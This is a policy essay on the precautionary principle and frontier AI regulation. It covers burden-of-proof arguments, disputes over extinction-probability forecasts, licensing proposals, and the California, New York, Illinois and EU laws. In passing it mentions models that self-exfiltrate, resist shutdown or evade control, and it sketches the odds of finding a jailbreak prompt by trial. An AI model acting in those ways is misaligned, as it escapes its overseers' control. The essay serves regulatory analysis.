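Druzin and colleagues read Rio's phrase "cost-effective measures" narrowly, though it seems to offer a reluctant government another way to avoid acting. They take a measure to be cost-effective if it is the cheapest way of reaching a goal, whether or not the goal is worth the money. A government could then reject an expensive safeguard if a cheaper one would do the same job, but it couldn't cite AI's profitability as a reason to reject every safeguard.

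### Who has to prove it to a court

Even if there is a duty to regulate, it doesn't follow that developers must prove their systems safe. To support that requirement, Druzin and colleagues turn to Judge Christopher Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice. New Zealand had asked the court to reopen its earlier case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the court refused. Weeramantry reasoned that where irreversible damage is possible, the party causing the threat may hold much of the information about it, as France did about test sites that New Zealand could not realistically survey. That party should therefore bear the burden of proof.

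A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life. But the professors admit that interpreting precaution as reversing the burden of proof in this way has not won sufficient international support. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

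Weeramantry's argument fits AI in part. A company knows what it trained a model on and how the model did in internal tests, and outsiders often don't. But some of the relevant information doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues note that new abilities appear without anyone programming them, and that people often discover them only after deployment. Reversing the burden would make companies disclose what they know and look for what they don't, but it wouldn't guarantee an answer. This is a serious problem for the standard Druzin and colleagues propose, which would keep any AI product off the market until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood". That is far more demanding than "acceptable limits", and possibly no large model could meet it. But the rule applies only to marketing, so a company could still train and use a dangerous model in its own laboratory.

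Precaution can also be read more weakly, as permitting states to regulate but not requiring it. The international lawyer James Crawford wrote that one can read the principle as justifying precautionary regulation even with "no clear evidence about a particular risk scenario". This reading is mainly useful as a defence in trade disputes. In a 2001 asbestos case, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government could cite the advice of such a minority to defend blocking imports of a frontier model, but it would break no rule by doing nothing.

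The permissive reading has firmer legal support than reversing the burden of proof, since trade and EU courts have repeatedly let states act before the science was settled. Unfortunately, it helps least with the greatest dangers, because it allows governments to regulate without requiring them to. If a laboratory in one country could kill everyone, its government's right to regulate it would do little to protect neighbouring countries if that government chose not to act.

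### Probabilities that nobody can check

Everything so far assumes that extinction by AI is a risk worth regulating. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the quoted probabilities of it are guesses. Their main figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, before GPT-4. The participants, who included "superforecasters" (people trained in methods for making better forecasts), spent months trying to persuade one another.

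| Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and the highest and lowest figures in the table by a factor of at least a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can say which figure is right, because the estimates rest on personal judgement. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Scientists can work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and the physics of collisions, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

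A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are reliable either. The essay gives the example of two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so hugely exaggerates rare dangers. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, so their scores barely differ. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference is around 0.01², or one part in 10,000, and each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish this from chance. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

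The result of an expected-value calculation depends enormously on the probability chosen. With eight billion people alive, a probability of 3 per cent means 240 million expected deaths, 0.38 per cent means about 30 million, and one in a million means 8,000. The first two would justify almost any expense, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a made-up number could lead governments to stop AI development. They put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, and think a state shouldn't restrict it because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They strongly disagree with the Center's sentence but call it "admirably blunt" because it gives no figures.

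One reply is that the uncertainty also weakens arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader, Aryeh Englander, asked in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He suggested that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. The demonstration with the two forecasters supports him, because if we can't use a track record to detect an exaggerated estimate of 1 per cent, we can't use it to confirm a sceptic's estimate of one in a million.

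The other reply is that precaution is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Opponents of AI regulation cite Cass Sunstein's criticism of strong precaution, but Druzin and colleagues point out that he makes an exception for potential catastrophes "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". For these he recommends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which calls for a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly measures. If he is right, showing that the probability estimates are worthless defeats the expected-value case for restrictions but not the precautionary one.

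Nobody can put a reliable probability on extinction from AI, but the same is true of an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention as a risk that governments sensibly ignore. A precautionary rule therefore needs some minimum of evidence, such as the sea tribunal's "plausible indications", and the two sides are closer than they look on whether AI meets it. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are more achievable and more meaningful than forecasts of extinction, provided that the tests reflect real tasks. The capability milestones of Bengio and colleagues are tests of that sort, and a regulator could enforce a rule based on them without accepting any particular probability of extinction.

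## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing is the most familiar way to put the burden of proof on developers. Ordinarily a company may release an AI model unless somebody stops it, but under a licensing law it needs approval first, so an authority that never answers an application has in effect refused it.

Under a licensing system, a company that has trained a model must apply for approval before selling access to it. The company has to run the tests and write up the evidence, and officials decide whether that evidence meets the law's standard. If they refuse, the company can usually appeal, but the model stays off the market while a court hears the case.

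Registration, mandatory testing and a power to block differ from licensing because they leave the company free to release its model by default. Registration requires the company to tell the authority that the model exists. Mandatory testing requires it to let somebody examine the model, though a bad result may have no consequences. A power to block lets officials stop a release or withdraw a model already on sale, but officials must start the process and show the danger, often in court, and people may be using the model in the meantime.

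The default matters a lot when officials are overworked. If companies finish thirty models in a year and the authority can examine only ten, the other twenty have to wait under a licensing law but go on sale unexamined if the authority only has a power to block. Cutting the authority's budget therefore tends to make a licensing law stricter and a power to block weaker.

Who bears the burden of proof also matters in more cases as the standard of proof rises. Suppose officials study the test results and conclude that a model is 70 per cent likely to be safe. If the standard is 95 per cent, a developer who must prove safety to get a licence fails, but so do officials who must prove danger, because they put it at only 30 per cent. The model therefore stays off the market if the developer has the burden and goes on sale if officials have it. The same is true for any probability of safety between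 5 and 95 per cent. If the standard is "more likely than not", the model goes on sale in either case, and the burden would matter only if the probability of safety were exactly 50 per cent.

### Five proposals from 2022 and 2023

Legal scholars proposed putting the burden of proof on developers before AI companies did. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) wanted the law to presume that high-risk AI is unlawful until its developer shows that it isn't unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. They admitted that this might seem unworkable when firms of all sizes already used AI, and suggested starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms.

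On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee, two weeks before he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. According to a transcript in HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence from anyone who broke its safety standards. Before deployment, a model would have to pass specific tests, including one of whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check the scores. Cheddar reported that the agency could be American or global. According to the law firm Pillsbury, some senators from both parties supported a federal agency.

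Altman's plan puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only for dangers that the agency has thought of. If nobody has written a test for a dangerous ability, a model with that ability can pass every test and go on sale.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues were more hesitant about licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They thought it was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. Supporters of licensing would therefore have to show that it was needed before any developer had to justify its model.

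Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it complied with safety standards, including risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring after release. A deployment licence would leave gaps, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally and try them out on paid testers, and some models may never go on general sale. A development licence would cover these cases by requiring good security and a risk assessment before a training run begins.

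The closest precedent for a development licence is probably the American programme that regulates dangerous germs and toxins. Most people who possess them must register with the government, follow handling rules, complete security assessments and accept inspections.

On 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for an AI law. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" (Inside Privacy, 2023). The text, published by Blumenthal's office, covers sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

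These conditions concern the developer's procedures, and the framework sets no result that a model has to achieve. A company with an excellent testing programme could therefore arguably keep its licence even if the tests produced alarming results.

*AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter from the youth movement Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, supported a regime "similar to" the senators', but its own requirements are much stricter. The regulator could not authorise an advanced system unless the developer demonstrated that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks. This is strong precaution, although the letter doesn't specify how convincing the demonstration must be.

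The two groups also wanted to end the quarrel between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophes. Evaluators would check for bias and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. One licence can cover both kinds of harm, because a regulator can refuse it on either ground. But the developer has to meet every standard, and people disagree far more about what "ethical" and "fair" mean than about whether a model can help build a bomb. The benefits of a general-purpose model are also hard to weigh when customers haven't yet found most of its uses.

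The letter recommends a body like the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is an odd model because American car makers certify their own vehicles and the agency does not approve them before sale. It can order a recall after establishing a defect, so it is an example of a regulator with the power to block.

### A testing bill and a voluntary review

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It includes a ban on deployment and a fine of at least $1 million a day, but it isn't a licensing bill.

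The bill would require anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would hand over the code, the training data and the weights (the model's adjustable parameters). A developer that refused to take part could not deploy the model. But the bill sets no pass mark and would not make release depend on officials' approval. Officials would send the developer a report on the risks they found, and the developer could then release the model whatever the test results.

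The bill's trigger is strongly precautionary, since a large enough training run is sufficient to set it off, but its remedy is mild. Alan Randall's argument that a remedy needs less evidence if it produces knowledge supports this combination. But the knowledge might be less useful than the senators hoped, because the "adverse AI incidents" whose likelihood the testers would estimate include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this covers a coding assistant that edits the wrong file as well as a system that resists being shut down.

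The bill might lead to licensing later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would recommend to Congress a permanent system with licensing requirements. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A blogger at Chemical Facility Security News (2025) thinks the bill is effectively regulation and would be "certain to morph" into formal regulation. He also notes that it provides no new funding.

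The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year. That would put most start-ups out of business, but a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose less than 2 per cent of that revenue, unless a court imposed a larger fine. By June 2026 the bill had two cosponsors and was still in committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

President Trump chose a weaker system of voluntary review in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

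The order gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever they find in those 30 days. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Its trigger is still better targeted than the one in S. 2938, because it depends on what a model can do, not its size.

Even this order was contentious. *New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), recounts that the administration abruptly withdrew an earlier version after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. After the final version was signed, the White House posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026).

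### Anthropic's power to block

The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for mandatory testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that governments should treat frontier models like aircraft, and that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards.

Amodei says Anthropic thought such rules were premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, shows that rules are no longer premature for cybersecurity. For that risk, his argument is closer to prevention than to precaution. He says biological risks and loss of control "may soon follow", and for those he is still asking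 governments to act before the harm occurs.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than "blocked or reversed" suggests. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for automated research that could worsen these dangers. They would publish the results and let an independent evaluator review their risk reports.

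For enforcement, Anthropic offers a menu of options. A government agency could act if any of these had happened:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

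The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The strictest suggested safeguard against overreach would require the agency to sue rather than rely on its own view of the risk.

If a well-qualified evaluator has all the time and access it wants and still can't tell whether a model is dangerous, nothing on Anthropic's list has happened, so the model stays on sale. Under a licensing law, the same report would probably keep it off the market. The rule about access does prevent a company from benefiting from uncertainty that it caused by keeping the evaluator out.

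OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the plan's evaluator could not block deployment. Altman's views had changed a good deal since he asked for tests that a model must pass. In May 2025 he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

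| Proposal | If the regulator does nothing | Burden of proof | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | No release | On the developer, for listed dangers | Pass marks on set tests |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | No release | On the developer | Compliance with safety standards |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | No licence | On the developer, about its procedures | The required programmes exist |
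| Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | No release | On the developer, about the system itself | Undefined |
| S. 2938 | Release, if the developer has cooperated | On nobody | None |
| Executive order | Release | On nobody | None |
| Anthropic | Release | Mostly on the agency | "Significant risk" of catastrophic harm |

Anthropic's proposal still goes far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that as of June 2026 the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones resembling what companies already did had become law.

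### The evidence behind drug and aircraft approval

AI Now and its partners used drug approval as their guide, while Amodei prefers aircraft regulation. Both comparisons assume that a developer could produce the kind of evidence that drug and aircraft regulators demand.

A drug company tests a fixed compound, at a stated dose for a stated disease, on people who resemble future patients. If thousands take it and none develop liver failure, the true rate is probably low. The same reasoning applies to a model that completes many test runs without failing. The drug result remains valid after the drug goes on sale because nobody is trying to make the drug fail.

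Many people deliberately try to make AI models fail, so the failure rate among ordinary users, which is roughly what a clinical trial measures, is a poor measure of the danger they pose. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. An ordinary user will almost never find such a prompt, but someone who tries a million prompts at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A skilled attacker will do better than chance and can then publish the prompt.

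Regulators expect any given catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No company can test for this directly, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and a crash requires both to fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or one in ten billion.

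That multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. With a language model, the same trick may defeat two safeguards, such as its training to refuse and a filter on its answers. Nobody has reliable failure rates for these safeguards against attackers who keep inventing new tricks.

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described tests for dangerous abilities as largely improvised. They wanted tests that were standardised, relied less on the evaluator's judgement and were stronger indicators of danger. They thought it was harder still to test whether people can control a model. The field has developed since then, but Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on "has yet to be built".

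A licence can require less than proof of safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* points to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and operate under special restrictions. Because these restrictions limit whom the aircraft can hurt, the regulator doesn't have to believe they are safe. A development licence could similarly require tight security and limited access while researchers study the model. The comparison is imperfect, because a thief who copies a model can run it anywhere, but a developer could produce the evidence that such a licence would require.

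Licensing could also take too long. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that in only four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A licence that took eight years would in effect be a ban. Lawmakers could give the regulator a deadline, but then they would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model is automatically approved, developers can again release models without the regulator's explicit approval, and the regulator only has the power to block them.

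### Incumbents, open models and weak regulators

Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than small ones, so critics suspect them of wanting licences to keep rivals out. Axios expected Anthropic's proposal to attract this accusation. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, accept that it can make incumbents more powerful and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Anthropic's thresholds exempt small companies, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to keep start-ups out. But because the exemption is based on revenue and spending, it also covers a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

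Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, thinks strict licensing would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways" (*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, 2023). He wants to balance defending society with "empowering society to defend itself", which he thinks requires openness. If only a few licensed companies have the best models, everyone else depends on them for protection.

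A power to block works worst for open models, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and no agency can reverse the release. Objecting to a dangerous open model is useful only before publication, which is an argument for requiring approval of open releases even if closed ones need only a power to block. Howard's argument is strongest where defenders can use a model as quickly as attackers can. This is plausible for software, which programmers can patch within days, but less so for a new virus, since a vaccine takes months.

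Under Anderljung and colleagues' proposal, a regulator would count an open model's ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk above what it would be without the model. This is sensible for information already in libraries, but it also means that one careless open release makes approval easier for every later model with the same ability.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worried that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as usual without facing real liability. An overworked licensing office might well approve applications without reading them, particularly if companies are impatient and know more about the technology than its staff do. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework partly addresses these concerns by letting victims sue licensed companies and by imposing strict conflict-of-interest rules on the regulator's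 staff. Under Anthropic's proposal, too, complying would not give companies immunity. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends waiting periods before officials can work for the companies they regulated, rotating roles within the agency, and hiring people who understand frontier models. Hiring them may be the hardest of these, since the agency would be competing with the companies it regulates.

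## How catastrophic-risk bills changed in the legislature

Several American states have passed bills on catastrophic risks from AI, but none of them created a licensing scheme. Legislatures publish the drafts of their bills, which show how much precaution lawmakers gave up in negotiation. A particularly clear case is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Both houses passed a much-altered version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

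### The first draft of SB 1047

The first draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and other models that would perform about as well. Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after later modifications.

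A hazardous capability was the ability to help cause any of these harms, if the harm would be much more difficult to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human
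- other threats of comparable severity

The requirement to rule out even a near-danger before training was less precautionary than it sounds, because the developer made the determination itself. The developer certified the result under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, but didn't need the agency's agreement.

Under the draft, a developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but it had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down, and follow a written protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against the listed harms. It could not start training or release the model if an "unreasonable risk" remained. These duties lasted until the developer could make the safety determination, a condition it could satisfy with evidence.

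The easiest way to make the determination was to show that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless. The most capable model can't pass that test, so the extra duties would have applied mainly to frontier models.

### From assurance to care

The 16 April amendments to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made two duties optional. A developer "may" make the determination, where the earlier version used "shall", and a developer that did so successfully now received a "limited duty exemption". The attorney general could still sue over violations but no longer had to. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

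The final text has no exemption. This made the bill stricter in one way, because a developer could no longer be excused from its duties by showing that its model was harmless. But it also removed the bill's condition for lifting those duties and its most demanding test of safety.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July, asking it to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes rather than enforce rules before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of the company's suggestions in August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that supported the bill. The most important change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which he defines as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

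Assurance concerns the result, while care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose no laboratory has a reliable test of whether a model can help design a new virus. A developer that runs the best tests available, hires respected biologists and finds nothing alarming has probably taken reasonable care, but it can't honestly assure anyone that the model lacks the ability. Gaps in the science therefore count against the developer if the law demands assurance, but mostly not if it demands care.

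Calvin justifies the change by pointing out that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers can't foresee every harm. The Wingspread statement would support the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Calvin also mentions a better reason, which is that reasonable care is the most common standard in American negligence law, so courts know how to apply it.

The California Legislature roughly reversed the bill's limits on enforcement between the first draft and the version it passed in August. The first draft let the attorney general seek a fine for any violation, but courts could take preventive steps, such as ordering the deletion of a model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In the version that passed, fines on developers for safety violations require death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent risk, so a developer that skipped its safety tests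 would probably not have been fined unless harm had occurred or was imminent. The clause on injunctions sets no such condition, but California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, Calvin notes, so the state would still have needed a strong case.

The final text also covers fewer models. It drops the clause about similar performance and requires a training run to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covers developers who fine-tune a covered model using more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The amendments removed the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to a nine-member board and an existing agency.

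Before the veto, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, complained in *Tech Policy Press* that lobbyists had turned the bill from a watchdog into a lapdog. I think this goes too far. The final text still forbids a developer to release a covered model, or to use it for anything except training and evaluation, if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also makes developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2026 and publish their safety protocols, which earlier versions required them to send only to the agency. But the bill no longer required developers to satisfy themselves that a danger was absent. After the August amendments, the state would have had to prove in court that the developer had been careless or the risk unreasonable.

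### The veto

Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialised models may prove just as dangerous as large ones. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

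The first complaint is that the bill covers too little, and the second is that it covers too much. Both are fair, since the bill would have imposed no duties on a small model that designs proteins and every duty on a giant model that only drafts emails. But a legislature could answer the first complaint by adding small, dangerous models without changing the duties on large ones.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he also wanted any Californian law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". It is hard to both act early and require empirical evidence when the harm has never happened. Newsom's position was consistent with the Rio Declaration, because he didn't cite uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but he required stronger evidence than SB 1047 had.

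### What California passed instead

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's duty of care and its ban on risky releases, although the veto message hardly discusses either. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Newsom had criticised.

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes its main duty on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or begun training a model above that threshold and that earned over $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any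 assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which turns voluntary promises into legal obligations, but it doesn't specify what the developer must promise. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" tasks such as setting danger thresholds and applying safeguards, and even a weak approach would meet that requirement. The developer may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model crossed a limit in its framework could therefore lawfully raise the limit.

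SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Two thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would cause $2 billion in losses, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

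According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft set the harm threshold at more than 100 people and required audits from 2030. The final text lowered the threshold to 50, which made it more precautionary, but dropped the audits, which made the remedy less so. The lower threshold adds little to a company's obligations when its duty is to write about the risk. It would have mattered more under SB 1047, where the definition of harm determined which models developers could not release.

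### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like the final SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute costs, and it banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It was also narrower than SB 1047 on causation, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

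Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, which contains no ban on release. They also lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

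In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which copies most of this and adds an annual audit by an independent firm. The auditor checks whether a company has complied, not whether its models are safe. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to theirs. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the audits begin in 2028, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

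| Text | People harmed | Damage | Covered models | Main duty | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first draft | "Mass casualties" from weapons | At least $500 million from cyberattacks or autonomous crime | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Rule out hazardous capabilities or accept extra duties | The developer, to itself |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million from cyberattacks or autonomous crime | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | The state, in court |
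| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | The state, about broken promises |
| RAISE Act, as passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | A safety protocol, and no release at unreasonable risk | The state, in court |
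| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | The state, about broken promises |
| SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with a yearly audit | The state, with an auditor's findings to draw on |

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether a nerve-agent attack that killed 60 people qualified. The same attack would exceed the threshold in SB 53 but, if nobody else was seriously hurt, would have fallen below the one in the original RAISE Act.

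In both California and New York, the legislature passed a ban on risky releases, which was dropped only after the governor became involved. Every draft since February 2024 has included the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts part of the burden of proof on developers. It bans a short list of practices, but it mostly sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, with extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it doesn't define the harm in deaths or euros.

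A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, the model stays in the category. This is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law treats the model as posing systemic risks until the company shows otherwise.

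Under California's SB 1047, the state would have lost in court if it was unclear whether a model posed a systemic risk. In the EU, the company loses in that situation because it has to convince the European Commission that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

But a company that can't prove its model harmless doesn't lose very much. It has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It can sell the model while it does this, which a licensing law would not allow. The Commission can separately have a model restricted or withdrawn, but only if it has grounds. The presumption therefore combines a strong rule on the burden of proof with a fairly mild remedy.

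### Is compute a good trigger?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and sets out criteria for them. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it. Training compute meets all three criteria well, but dangerous abilities do badly on the first because a developer can't test for them until it has a model.

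However, compute becomes a worse measure of a model's ability as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2025, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027. After three years, a model as capable as those California meant to cover would fall below even the European threshold.

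The first draft of SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. But as methods improve, that clause would cover more and more small companies, and they may not know in advance how well their models will perform.

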